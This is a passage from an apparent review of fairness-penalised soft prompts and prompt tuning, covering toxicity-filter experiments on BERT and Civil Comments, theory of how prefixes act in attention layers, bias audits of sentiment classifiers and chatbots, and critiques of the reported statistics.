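This is evidence for the theory because no term in the training loss explicitly rewards religious words, and training could have picked any words in BERT's vocabulary. But the group classifier is a different network from the toxicity filter, so the result doesn't show that the filter uses the religious signals in the prompts as the theorem describes. The study also didn't compare these prompts with ones trained for accuracy alone, which might contain religious words too.

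A more direct test would attach the prompt to comments about Muslims and check whether the "Muslim" probability falls. The theorem requires it to fall almost to zero, and a reading of 0.98 on the prompt alone may not be enough for that. If 0.98 is taken literally, the odds are 49:1 in favour of the group. Adding the prompt to a text with 20:1 evidence against the group would then give odds of about 2.5:1, or a probability of 0.71, while a text with 20:1 evidence in favour would be at 0.999. The difference between the two texts would shrink from 0.90 to 0.29, which is a large reduction but still far from the limit in the theorem.

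Zhang and colleagues also report how the three prompts change the filter's toxicity score for one harmless comment, "muslims need to take a look in the mirror". The score is 0.149 without a prompt and between 0.054 and 0.073 with one. The theory predicts this drop, but it would also occur if the prompts lowered the score of every comment, and the example includes no comment about another group for comparison.

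### A simpler explanation: the filter flags less

A prompt could narrow a gap without affecting how the classifier uses group information. This is reasoning rather than a finding. Suppose the prompt lowers every comment's log-odds of toxicity by 0.74. A comment's toxicity probability would fall from 0.09 to 0.045, and another's from 0.04 to 0.019. The difference between them roughly halves, so the change would reduce a penalty on the difference in average scores.

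The two explanations predict different changes in the false positive rates. Take a filter that flags 9% of harmless comments about group A and 4% of those about group B, and assume that only the group words cause the difference:

| | No prompt | Every text looks like group B | The filter flags half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 9% | 4% | 4.5% |
| Group B | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| Difference | 5 points | 0 | 2.5 points |
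| Ratio | 2.25 | 1 | 2.25 |

If the prompt works by imitating group B, the rate for group B should barely change, but if the filter just flags less, both rates should fall in proportion. Publishing each group's rate before and after adding the prompt therefore gives readers most of what they need to distinguish these explanations, which a single bias score doesn't show.

Lowering all the log-odds by 0.74 has the same effect on decisions as raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.68, which needs no training. As a control, one could therefore raise the original filter's cut-off until it flags as many comments as the prompted filter does, and then compare the gaps. If the prompted filter's gap is still smaller, only that difference is due to something other than flagging fewer comments.

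A prompt can easily learn to flag fewer comments as toxic. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) trained prefixes on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which has no knowledge of language. The prefixes did barely better than always giving the most common answer, and they seem to have learned to do just that. In toxicity data the most common answer is "not toxic", so the task loss does little to stop a prompt from learning to flag less.

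The explanations can both be partly right. A prompt might lower all the scores and lower those for group A by more.

### What a prompt can change in a frozen model

A more general theory covers what any prompt can do to a transformer, the type of network used in BERT, T5, Llama and nearly all other current language models. In a transformer's attention layers, each position in the text takes a weighted average of information from other positions. The weights depend on how well the positions match, so the same prompt can affect different texts differently.

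In principle, the effect of a fixed prompt can be tailored to each input as finely as one likes. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves this for a one-layer transformer with random, untrained weights. For any function in a broad class, there is a soft prompt, the same for every input, that makes the network approximate that function. The prompt acts as a lookup table in which each vector stores the function's value at one point. Attention averages the stored values, giving most weight to the points nearest the input.

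The table has to be long. Under Hsu and Lai's error bound, halving the error takes about 64 times as many vectors for a function with bounded slope on data that vary in 10 dimensions. Zhang and colleagues use five vectors in total.

Earlier proofs of this kind have a different weakness. As *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues, they use networks whose weights someone designed to make prompting work, and they don't describe pretrained models. One such result, cited in *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), is that a single attention head is enough for a prefix-tuned transformer to approximate any continuous function. When the weights are fixed in advance, the results can be much less favourable. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that for a one-layer transformer under certain assumptions,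 there are datasets of just two examples that no prompt can fit, however long.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out what a prefix does inside an attention layer with arbitrary weights. Let $t_i$ be the layer's output at position $i$ of the text without a prefix. With a single prefix vector $s$, the output becomes

$$t_i' = a_i\, W_V s + (1 - a_i)\, t_i$$

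where $a_i$ is the share of attention that goes to the prefix and $W_V$ is a frozen matrix. The prefix adds something in a fixed direction, $W_V s$, and shrinks everything that came from the text by the same factor. For example, suppose one position gives 60% of its attention to "muslims" and 20% to "mirror". If a prefix takes half the attention, those shares become 30% and 10%, and "muslims" still gets three times as much as "mirror".

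A prompt therefore cannot make the first attention layer ignore only the group words, because it reduces attention to all the words by the same factor. The direction it adds may work like the false group evidence in Zhang and colleagues' theory, but any selective effect on group words must arise in later layers. Petrov and colleagues show that a prefix can change the attention pattern in the following layer, though in fewer ways than retraining can.

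Their experiments suggest that prompts can bring out skills a model already has but are poor at teaching new ones. They trained a small transformer to sort numbers in ascending order. Retraining all its weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but training only a prefix got 0%. Another small model had learned four tasks, but its input did not indicate which one to perform. Adding a single prefix vector made it perform any chosen task with at least 90% accuracy. In a deeper model, a prefix could combine two familiar tasks (93%) but could not teach the model to count repeated numbers (1%). LoRA learned the counting task with 92% accuracy using no more parameters than a prefix that scored 0%, so a lack of parameters does not explain such failures.

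A fairness prompt might therefore work well on a model that can already tell an attack on a group from a neutral mention of it, because the prompt only has to make the model rely on that ability. If the model never learned the distinction, a prompt probably can't supply it. Fairness prompts would then work better on large general-purpose models than on a small filter trained on biased comments.

It is unclear how far these limits apply to the fairness studies. Petrov and colleagues mostly used toy problems, and they analysed only soft prompts placed before the text. Zhang and colleagues place theirs after it, and Petrov and colleagues leave open whether such a prompt can do more. In BERT, every position can also attend to every other, so from the second layer onwards the prompt's own vectors contain information from the text.

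### Evidence from coin flips

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, find similar limits using an argument close to that of Zhang and colleagues. They treat a pretrained model as inferring from its input what kind of data it has been given, so a prompt is extra evidence that shifts this inference.

They trained small networks to predict flips of coins with random biases, then tuned prompts for particular coins. A soft prompt of six vectors made the networks predict a coin with a 20% bias as well as possible. No prompt of six actual flips could match it, because six flips are weak evidence about a coin. Soft vectors can thus carry more evidence than real tokens, and a short fairness prompt would need that extra evidence to outweigh a text full of group words. However, prompts fell short of the optimum when their vectors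 had to be weighted averages of the vocabulary vectors, a restriction that Zhang and colleagues also impose. The restriction is much tighter with two tokens than with BERT's large vocabulary, so it may not matter much in practice.

When the target was a mixture of two coins with biases of 20% and 80%, retraining the weights reached the optimum but no prompt did, even with 25 vectors. A prompt could make the model predict as if it were seeing one known coin, but not as if the coin could be either of exactly two. If this carries over to text, a prompt could more easily make a classifier treat every comment as if it concerned one particular group, as in the theorem, than like an average over several groups.

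### When the prompt drowns out the text

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, dispute part of Petrov and colleagues' account. They agree that a prefix cannot change relative attention within a single layer, but they find that the attention pattern in the final layer changes substantially in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. This evidence is weak because the attention maps come from only two texts. It does fit with Petrov and colleagues' result that a prefix can affect the layers after it.

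Wang and colleagues attribute the main problem to the share $a_i$. A long prefix takes attention away from the text, and a short one has little influence on a long text. If attention were spread evenly, five vectors would receive 20% of it alongside a 20-token comment but only 2.4% alongside a 200-token comment. The same fairness prompt might then correct short comments but have almost no effect on long ones. Attention in a real model is far from even, but gaps would still be worth reporting separately by length.

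They also compared a 3-billion-parameter model's internal representations with and without a prefix, using a similarity score that is 1 when nothing changes. The score was 0.88 with 16 vectors per layer, 0.82 with 32 and 0.80 with 64. For LoRA it was 0.998, even though LoRA performed better on the tasks they tested, so a prefix can change a model's representations a lot without improving its performance much.

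*All You Need is One* (2025) found that trained vectors in the layers of T5-Base attend mostly to one another and only slightly to the text. This limits how well the vectors can adapt to each input. But the text can still attend to the vectors, so a prompt that barely attends to the text may shift every prediction.

In the extreme case, the input text no longer affects the answer, and a classifier that ignores its input has no gap between groups. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that if a written prompt is long enough, a transformer gives nearly the same answer to all queries of the same length that end in the same token. This result comes from the same dilution, but the theorem does not cover soft prompts. It also requires answers longer than the queries, so it does not cover a filter that answers "Yes" or "No".

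This is consistent with what happened when Zhang and colleagues went from five vectors to 20. Their filter lost accuracy and ended up barely more accurate than one that flags nothing.

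## Audits of group gaps after ordinary prompt tuning

Judging whether a fairness penalty helps requires knowing the group gaps that arise when soft prompts are trained only for accuracy. Tian and colleagues built sentiment classifiers with ordinary prompt tuning and measured their false positive rate gaps. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots' answers to questions about stereotypes before and after tuning.

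### Gaps in sentiment classifiers

Tian and colleagues trained prompts of eight vectors, with no written instructions, to make frozen models label a text as positive, negative or neutral. They trained separate prompts on tweets (SemEval) and film reviews (SST-5). The models were five sizes of OPT, from 350 million to 13 billion parameters, and two sizes of Galactica, a model trained on scientific text. A later version of the study replaces Galactica with two sizes of LLaMA.

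Prompt tuning results vary with the random seed, so each gap is an average over five prompts, the ones with the best validation accuracy out of 15 trained for each model and dataset.

The test sentences come from templates in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah, 2021). Each template has an obvious sentiment and a blank for a group word. For example, "Being ___ feels like a trap" is negative whichever word fills the blank, and "I identify as ___" is neutral.

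A classifier with three labels can make two kinds of false positive. It makes a flattering mistake when it labels a negative or neutral sentence positive, and a harmful one when it labels a positive or neutral sentence negative. A group is worse off if it gets fewer flattering mistakes or more harmful ones than the other groups.

Tian and colleagues show the sizes of the gaps only in charts, but they tabulate how consistent the gaps are. Each figure below is the number of models (out of seven) in which the group's rate was significantly high, minus the number in which it was significantly low:

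| Sentences about people who are | Tweets: harmful mistakes | Tweets: flattering mistakes | Reviews: harmful mistakes | Reviews: flattering mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Adult | −6 | +2 | −1 | +5 |
| Old | +1 | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Heterosexual | −2 | −2 | −1 | −4 |
| Homosexual | +6 | +1 | +6 | −2 |
| Asexual | +5 | −5 | +3 | −7 |

The clearest pattern is that all seven models made fewer flattering mistakes on sentences about asexual people after tuning on film reviews. With either dataset, six of the seven models made harmful mistakes more often on sentences about homosexual people. The models made somewhat fewer mistakes of both kinds on sentences about heterosexual people, so it is hard to say whether they favoured this group.

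The later version also covers disability, using OPT and LLaMA with prompts trained on film reviews. Sentences about chronic illness had a large gap in harmful mistakes, and those about hearing, mobility or sight impairments often had fewer flattering mistakes. Part of the gap for chronic illness may arise because "illness" is itself a negative word. The gap would still matter to an operator, because the classifier would misjudge neutral texts about ill people.

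All the models classified the same sentences, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. The confidence intervals reflect differences between the five prompts, so they don't show how much the gaps would change with new templates. Tian and colleagues also measured the gaps only after tuning, so their results don't show whether tuning widened or narrowed them.

### Does a trained prompt avoid the auditor's bias?

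Tian and colleagues argue that trained prompts are well suited to audits because an auditor who writes an instruction may choose words that push the answers one way, and training removes that choice. They also hypothesize that the prompt will pick up less bias from the training data than full retraining would, because it has only about 0.003% as many parameters as the model. They acknowledge, however, that the quality of the tuning data strongly affects the prompt.

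People still wrote the test sentences, chose the group words and decided what counts as neutral, even though training removes the wording of the instruction. In this study, a mildly positive tweet counted as neutral, while a mildly positive film review counted as positive. A prompt trained on the reviews would therefore probably label more borderline sentences positive than one trained on the tweets, whatever the model's own biases.

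The tuning data affected how the classifier favored adults over other age groups. It did so mainly by making more flattering mistakes about adults when the prompts were trained on film reviews, and mainly by making fewer harmful ones when they were trained on tweets. The frozen weights were identical in both cases, so the difference must come from the prompts.

*Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) tested 219 competition entries on pairs of sentences such as "My daughter feels devastated" and "My son feels devastated". Most entries consistently gave slightly higher scores to one gender or race, but which group scored higher varied. Of 46 entries that rated anger, 21 gave higher scores to the sentences about women, 13 to those about men, and 12 showed no significant difference. All 46 had the same training tweets, so other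 parts of each system, such as word lists and pretrained components, must have contributed to the variation in direction.

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, found more direct evidence that prompts absorb patterns from their training data. They trained prompts to make BERT complete facts, such as the city where Dante was born. Trained vectors raised accuracy from 31.1% with written prompts to 48.6%, but that gain may not come entirely from facts stored in BERT. When they replaced BERT's weights with random numbers, which store no facts, trained prompts still produced some correct answers. Mostly the prompts had learned the most common answer, and some had apparently also learned which names go with which answers.

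Zhong and colleagues then split the facts by whether simple models could predict them from the training data. Trained prompts beat written ones by 34 percentage points on the predictable facts and by 9 points on the rest. The trained prompts thus drew out some real knowledge, but much of the improvement may have come from the training data. Zhong and colleagues warn that prompts trained this way are likely to learn stereotypes, because they pick up links between names and answers. A sentiment prompt could pick up links between group words and labels in the same way.

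*Probing via Prompting* reports more mixed results. Its prefixes learned almost nothing on a random network but could learn arbitrary patterns on a pretrained one. When the researchers assigned each word a random part of speech, a prefix on pretrained GPT-2 learned to give the assigned tag 74% of the time, compared with 7% for always giving the most common tag. The prefix had 200 vectors in every layer, or about 3.7 million parameters, roughly 90 times as many as the largest prompt in Tian and colleagues' study. An eight-vector prompt can't memorise nearly as much, but it wouldn't need to memorise much to associate one group word with negative sentiment.

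An audit with a trained prompt therefore measures the model and the prompt together. This is the right measurement if an operator plans to deploy exactly that combination, but it is a problem for claims about the model alone, such as the claim that OPT is biased against asexual people. To support such a claim, an auditor could train prompts on several datasets, write a few more by hand, and check whether the gap appears with all of them.

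### Chatbots before and after tuning

Taraghi and colleagues did measure a baseline before tuning. They used LoRA, IA³, prompt tuning and P-tuning to tune four chat models on ordinary conversations. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters and came from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Gemma families. IA³ learns vectors that scale some of each layer's activations. P-tuning is a variant of prompt tuning in which a small extra network generates the soft prompt.

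The models were tested on a corrected version of BBQ-Lite, a set of nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions covering nine kinds of bias, including age, race and religion. In one question, a boy and a girl talk to their teacher after a maths class, and the model must choose who is bad at maths. The ambiguous version doesn't reveal which child it is, so the correct answer is "Unknown". The other version makes clear that it is the boy.

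The study reports accuracy and a bias score for each version. For questions with a clear answer, the bias score is

$$2 \times \frac{\text{answers that match the stereotype}}{\text{all answers other than "Unknown"}} - 1$$

If 60 of 100 such answers match the stereotype, the score is 0.2, and an even split gives 0. For ambiguous questions, the score is also multiplied by the share of wrong answers, so a model that usually answers "Unknown" gets a score near 0. Before tuning, accuracy on ambiguous questions ranged from 28% for Gemma to 95% for Qwen.

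In the main experiments, prompt tuning and P-tuning significantly lowered accuracy on both ambiguous and unambiguous questions. LoRA significantly lowered it only on ambiguous questions, and IA³ had no significant effect on accuracy. None of the four methods significantly changed the overall bias scores.

The next table gives average changes from the untuned models in one set of runs, which used a low learning rate and five passes through the data. Accuracy is in percentage points, and a negative change in a bias score means less bias:

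| Method | Accuracy, ambiguous | Accuracy, clear | Bias, ambiguous | Bias, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning, 20 vectors | −9.4 | −12.5 | −0.040 | −0.001 |
| Prompt tuning, 50 vectors | −26.7 | −13.5 | −0.021 | +0.019 |
| Prompt tuning, 100 vectors | −32.8 | −24.3 | −0.061 | +0.003 |
| P-tuning, 20 vectors | −21.6 | −9.6 | −0.002 | +0.021 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | −5.9 | +0.2 | +0.007 | 0.000 |
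| IA³ | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Longer prompts did worse on average, but no difference between any two lengths was statistically significant. The lack of significance is weak evidence that length doesn't matter, because with only four base models the test can't produce a p-value below 0.125, however large the difference.

A steady bias score is not necessarily a good result when accuracy falls. A model that picked the boy or the girl at random would get every ambiguous question wrong and still have a bias score of about 0. Prompt tuning may have made the models worse at identifying questions that did not give enough information to answer, without making their answers more stereotyped.

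The overall scores also don't show some differences between categories. Prompt tuning significantly reduced bias on ambiguous questions about age, but significantly increased it on clear questions about race and physical appearance. With nine categories and two bias scores, about one significant result is likely by chance, so these three findings need replication.

### How far the chatbot results can be trusted

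Some of the prompts badly damaged the chatbots. Taraghi and colleagues excluded runs that crashed or produced very poor conversation, which removed at least 15 of the 18 prompt-tuning runs on Llama. The averages may therefore understate the harm from prompt tuning, and its results for Llama come from at most three runs.

The training settings may also have put prompt tuning at a disadvantage. Taraghi and colleagues used learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.001 and kept the default settings of Hugging Face's tuning library, which starts soft prompts from random vectors. LoRA and IA³ start with no effect on the model, so after very little training they would leave it almost unchanged, while prompt tuning would still put nearly random vectors in front of every question. The zeros for IA³ in the table fit this explanation. But it probably doesn't explain everything, since the higher learning rate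 gave worse accuracy on ambiguous questions across all four methods.

Taraghi and colleagues conclude that LoRA and IA³ are usually safer choices than prompt-based methods. For fairness, the evidence is stronger for IA³, which did significantly better than prompt tuning on both accuracy measures, whereas LoRA did not differ significantly from prompt tuning on any of the four overall measures. *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (2025) also describes mixed findings on LoRA, which in some studies matches full retraining and in others preserves unwanted biases, depending on its rank, the base model and the training data.

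It is also uncertain how much these results apply to a deployed classifier. BBQ tests whether a chatbot falls back on stereotypes when choosing between two people. A toxicity filter makes a separate decision about each comment and usually can't answer "Unknown", so the study's largest effect, the loss of accuracy on ambiguous questions, has no direct counterpart. A filter could also have a wide gap in false positive rates between groups for reasons BBQ doesn't test, such as treating the word "gay" as a sign of abuse.

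Different measures of bias often give conflicting results. *Fair Enough* (2023), a paper on how to evaluate fairness methods, cites earlier work that found no reliable correlation between bias in a model's internal representations and gaps in its task performance. That finding doesn't apply directly to BBQ, which measures answers rather than representations, but it is still a reason to measure error rates on the classifier's own task instead of inferring them from a chatbot's BBQ score.

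### From finding a gap to removing it

An audit like Tian and colleagues' can show that a particular classifier makes more harmful mistakes about one group on a particular set of texts. It can't identify the cause, because the frozen model, the tuning data and the test sentences could each produce the same gap. Changing one of these at a time would help separate their effects. For instance, if a gap disappears when the auditor replaces the tweets with film reviews, the model's weights alone can't explain it.

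An audit also cannot show whether a fairness penalty would remove the gap. Training for accuracy finds one prompt among many that may be about equally accurate, and the others could have larger or smaller gaps. Repeating the training with different seeds gives some idea of the range of gaps. Suppose 15 prompts trained this way have similar accuracy, but their gaps range from 2 to 8 percentage points. An operator could then choose a fairer prompt without using a fairness penalty, after checking on fresh data that its small gap was not luck. A penalty would have to do better than this to be worth the extra work. If all 15 gaps were close to 8 points, a penalty might still work, because none of those prompts was trained to reduce the gap.

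## Experiments on toxic-comment classifiers

Zhang and colleagues ran an early test of whether a soft prompt trained with a fairness penalty can narrow the group gaps in a toxicity filter. They used BERT, a small model by current standards, as the filter and took the comments from Civil Comments. The best prompts cut the filter's bias scores by 80% or more and lowered its accuracy by 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points. Only 11.3% of the comments are toxic, so the filter could have become much worse at finding them despite the small drop in accuracy.

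### Setting up the test

Zhang and colleagues trained BERT to detect toxicity on 223,858 comments and then froze it. They tuned the prompts on 45,180 other comments, used a further 45,180 to choose which version of each prompt to keep, and measured the results on 133,782. The groups covered gender, sexual orientation, race and religion.

Zhang and colleagues used the adversarial penalty to train separate five-vector prompts for equalized odds and demographic parity, trying five penalty weights for each. They ran every setting three times with different random seeds and reported the averages.

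In the soft version, each vector is a weighted average of BERT's vocabulary vectors. One position might be 60% "parish" and 40% "body". An update can make some weights negative or make their total differ from 1, so the program corrects them after each step.

The hard version keeps the same weights but gives BERT a single actual word, the one with the largest weight, so the position above would become "parish". This makes training harder because a small change in the weights usually leaves the chosen word, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Zhang and colleagues solve this by running BERT on the single word but updating the weights as if they had not been rounded to one word. An operator could type the resulting words into a system that accepts only text.

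### Bias and accuracy at each penalty weight

These are the results for the soft version. Lower bias scores are better (Zhang and colleagues print them with a minus sign):

| λ, equalized odds | Accuracy | Bias score | λ, demographic parity | Accuracy | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 92.3% | 0.054 | No prompt | 92.2% | 0.036 |
| 0 | 92.0% | 0.040 | 0 | 91.9% | 0.018 |
| 0.1 | 91.6% | 0.026 | 0.5 | 91.1% | 0.012 |
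| 10 | 91.8% | 0.042 | 5 | 91.3% | 0.009 |
| 20 | 91.7% | 0.025 | 20 | 90.1% | 0.005 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.011 | 100 | 90.7% | 0.001 |

The hard version did somewhat worse. At its highest penalty weights, it reached 0.014 on equalized odds with 90.1% accuracy, and 0.002 on demographic parity with 89.3% accuracy.

Part of the improvement came without any penalty. With λ = 0, the prompt trains only for accuracy, yet the demographic parity score halved, from 0.036 to 0.018. The difference is well within the reported error, but it may also reflect how Zhang and colleagues selected models. They kept the version of the original filter with the best validation accuracy, but for every fairness method, including the λ = 0 runs, they kept the version with the best validation bias score. Retraining BERT at λ = 0 also gave a lower equalized odds score than the original filter, 0.033 against 0.054. The λ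 = 0 row is therefore a better baseline for measuring the penalty's effect. From that baseline, the prompt's equalized odds score fell from 0.040 to 0.011 and its demographic parity score from 0.018 to 0.001.

The equalized odds scores didn't fall steadily as λ rose. At λ = 10 the score was 0.042, slightly worse than with no penalty. The hard version was just as uneven, scoring 0.034 at λ = 20 and 0.023 at λ = 200, but 0.009 at λ = 50 in a separate test. With three runs per setting, some of the best results are probably due to chance.

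The published standard deviations contain errors, so it is hard to say how much luck was involved. For the original filter's equalized odds score, one table gives a standard deviation of 0.025 and two others give 0.005, and these values are swapped for demographic parity. The fall in equalized odds from 0.054 to 0.011 is clearly statistically significant if 0.005 is right, but not quite significant if 0.025 is. Some other values are impossible. For example, the soft prompt's demographic parity score at λ = 20 appears as 0.005 ± 0.023, but three scores that can't be negative and average 0.005 can't have a standard deviation above about 0.01.

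### Retraining and post-processing

Zhang and colleagues compared the prompt with two ways of training BERT's own weights against an adversary. One used the full training set, and the other fine-tuned the finished filter on the 45,180 tuning comments. They also tested four methods that change the filter's predictions afterwards. For the adversarial methods, the table shows the highest penalty weight before accuracy fell to about 88.8%:

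| Method | Equalized odds: accuracy | Bias score | Demographic parity: accuracy | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt, highest λ | 91.7% | 0.011 | 90.7% | 0.001 |
| Adversarial training, full training set | 91.9% | 0.023 | 90.5% | 0.018 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning, tuning set | 92.4% | 0.042 | 90.9% | 0.007 |
| Equalized odds post-processing | 91.5% | 0.031 | 91.3% | 0.032 |
| Calibrated equalized odds | 92.2% | 0.057 | 92.2% | 0.044 |
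| Reject option | 87.4% | 0.101 | 88.6% | 0.152 |
| Disparate impact remover | 92.2% | 0.034 | 91.7% | 0.017 |

Measured by equalized odds, the soft prompt had about half the bias of full adversarial training at nearly the same accuracy. It also needed group labels for only a fifth as many comments. Measured by demographic parity, its advantage over adversarial fine-tuning was smaller.

The comparison probably favors the prompt, because the adversarial methods were tested at so few penalty weights. For equalized odds, fine-tuning had little effect at λ = 0.7 and reached 88.8% accuracy with zero bias at λ = 1. A value between those two may produce a useful filter, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test any.

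The post-processing results also look weaker than they should. Reject option changes uncertain decisions to favour disadvantaged groups, but here it quadrupled the demographic parity gap, which suggests a setup problem. The disparate impact remover, which makes the groups' score distributions more alike while preserving the ranking within each group, did reasonably well, but it had an advantage because Zhang and colleagues applied it directly to the test predictions.

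### How many vectors the prompt needs

In another test, Zhang and colleagues held λ fixed and varied the length of the soft prompt:

| Vectors | Equalized odds: accuracy | Bias score | Demographic parity: accuracy | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0% | 0.051 | 91.7% | 0.011 |
| 2 | 92.1% | 0.038 | 91.2% | 0.007 |
| 5 | 91.7% | 0.011 | 91.7% | 0.002 |
| 10 | 90.6% | 0.009 | 90.6% | 0.002 |
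| 20 | 91.0% | 0.004 | 89.0% | 0.001 |

A single prompt vector cut the demographic parity score by two-thirds but barely changed the equalized odds score. This is consistent with the theorem about false group evidence, since more vectors can carry more such evidence. The same result could also occur if a longer prompt just made the classifier flag fewer comments.

The study's most impressive result is for demographic parity, with a five-vector prompt that used λ = 50. This prompt nearly matched the bias score at λ = 100 and was a full point more accurate. The main trade-off results do not include λ = 50.

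### What the accuracy figures can hide

The adversarial runs that ended at 88.8% accuracy with no bias had probably stopped detecting toxicity, since a filter that flags nothing scores 88.7%. A model can also show little bias by flagging everything. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) lists results for 56 language models on Civil Comments questions, where 29.4% of the comments were toxic. OPT-66B had a demographic parity gap of only 0.2 percentage points, but its accuracy was 29.5%, about what a model would get by calling every comment toxic.

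The soft prompts' losses look larger when measured against the 88.7% accuracy of a filter that flags nothing. The original filter was about 3.6 points better than that. The equalized odds prompt kept 3.0 of those points, the demographic parity prompt at λ = 100 kept 2.0, and the hard version, at 89.3%, kept 0.6. Averaging can also hide a failed run. Two filters at 91.7% and one that flags nothing would average 90.7%, the same as the figure at λ = 100.

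Even 91.7% leaves a lot of room. These invented filters match the accuracies before and after tuning for equalized odds:

| Filter | Toxic comments caught | Harmless comments flagged | All comments flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 60% | 3.6% | 10.0% | 92.3% |
| After tuning, first possibility | 53% | 3.4% | 9.0% | 91.7% |
| After tuning, second possibility | 35% | 1.1% | 4.9% | 91.7% |

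Both possibilities give the same published accuracy. The first would be a modest sacrifice for a large gain in fairness. In the second, the filter flags half as many comments and misses nearly two-thirds of the toxic ones.

Flagging less is still unlikely to explain the whole result, and for demographic parity we can calculate a limit on its effect. Only 11.3% of comments are toxic, so a filter that flags nothing is 88.7% accurate. Any accuracy above that equals the share of comments flagged correctly minus the share flagged wrongly. The tuned filter is 90.7% accurate, so it must flag at least 2.0% of comments. The original filter is 92.2% accurate, so it can have wrongly flagged at most 7.8% of comments and flagged at most 19.1% in total. The tuned filter therefore flags at least about a tenth as many comments as the original. If every group's rate had fallen in the same proportion, the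 bias score would have dropped from 0.036 to about 0.004 at best, but Zhang and colleagues report 0.001.

A similar calculation for equalized odds is less conclusive. If the error gaps shrank only because the filter flagged proportionally fewer comments, a fall from 0.054 to 0.011 would mean that it caught at most a fifth of toxic comments and that its accuracy was at most 91.0%. The reported accuracy is 91.7%, which is above that limit. But if nearly all of the original score came from false positives, the filter could have removed most of the gap by flagging fewer harmless comments, and still caught many toxic ones.

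Neither calculation replaces a direct test, because a higher cut-off may not lower every group's rate by the same proportion. Zhang and colleagues don't report each group's error rates or a comparison with the original filter at a higher cut-off.

Separating false positives from false negatives matters because the two error rates can behave very differently. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) reports them separately for classifiers trained on Jigsaw, the collection behind Civil Comments. For one classifier with no fairness training, the false positive and false negative disparities were 0.5 and 10 for race, 0.03 and 12 for gender, and 5.8 and 31 for religion. A fairness method can also reduce one error while increasing the other. A debiasing method in *UNMASK* (2026) made a Civil Comments classifier more accurate on harmless comments about all eight identity groups, but less accurate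 on toxic ones. Fewer harmless comments by people in those groups would be removed, but more abuse aimed at them would stay up.

Group sizes are missing too, and these rates are noisy for small groups. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) reports a test sample of 20,000 comments with 276 in the "white" group, 146 in the "black" group and 83 in the "jewish" group. If 8% of those 83 were toxic, as in the full dataset, the group's false negative rate would depend on about seven comments.

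Zhang and colleagues used a much larger test set, but a score of 0.001 is still surprisingly low given the noise. Suppose a filter's true flag rate is 2% in each of four groups of 10,000 comments. Chance alone would give it a demographic parity score of 0.004 or 0.005, because the measure sums each group's distance from the overall rate. Without the group sizes, it is unclear how a working filter could score as low as 0.001.

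### Newer experiments

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a soft prompt with a fairness penalty to detect toxicity or hate speech on a current model. *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* covers other fairness methods on Civil Comments. Cherepanova and colleagues trained soft prompts with a penalty on larger models, but the task was classifying personal records.

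In the most useful recent comparison, *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) tested 36 written prompts on Civil Comments with Gemma 3 12B, a Google model about 100 times the size of BERT. Of these prompts, 25 came from automatic search methods, and the other 11 were one-line edits that made the starting prompt stricter or more lenient. They aimed to raise balanced accuracy, the average of a classifier's accuracy on toxic and on harmless comments, for the group where it was lowest.

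Most prompts changed how readily the model flagged comments, but none made it significantly better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. The best prompt raised balanced accuracy for the lowest-scoring group by 1.9 percentage points. Marchenko and Somov calculated that the best of 36 prompts would gain 2.7 points on average by chance if none was truly better than the starting prompt.

With one of their prompts, the model flagged about 25% of the harmless comments that mention Black people, down from 47%. But it also caught only 61% of the toxic comments that mention them, down from 82%, and balanced accuracy for the group barely changed (67.7% to 67.9%). Reporting only the false positive rate would have made this look like a large improvement.

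The one-line edits are a simple control for this problem, and they don't account for every gain. On toxic comments in Amharic, one optimized prompt had a balanced accuracy 5.1 points higher than the best edit, with a false positive rate within the range of the edits' rates.

Experiments on images give stronger evidence that trained vectors can help the worst-off group. Phan, Wilson and Lei (2024), in *Controllable Prompt Tuning For Balancing Group Distributional Robustness*, trained a small new output layer and vectors inside every layer of a frozen image model. They chose updates that balance the groups' losses instead of adding a fairness penalty. One task was to tell landbirds from waterbirds when the background usually matches the type of bird. Training the same number of parameters for accuracy alone gave 97.5% average accuracy but only 64.4% on the worst group, such as waterbirds photographed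 on land. The balancing method raised worst-group accuracy to 93.5% and lowered the average to 96.3%.

The two versions had the same frozen model and the same number of trained parameters, so the gain must come mainly from the training objective. The groups in this test are combinations of bird and background, so a model that always gave the same answer would score zero on some of them. This rules out the trivial solution that makes the toxicity results hard to interpret. However, the result may not carry over to toxicity filters, because bird backgrounds are a much simpler problem than comments in which the same word can signal both abuse and the group it targets.

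## Experiments on personal records written out as text

The most direct test of fairness-trained soft prompts on larger language models uses census and credit records. Cherepanova and colleagues first released the study in December 2024 and published it at a conference on AI and ethics in October 2025. They trained eight prompts, one for each combination of two models and four datasets. Six of the eight brought the rates of positive predictions for men and women to within about 10% of each other. Accuracy fell with six of the eight, and methods that need less computation mostly did better.

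### From a table row to a prediction

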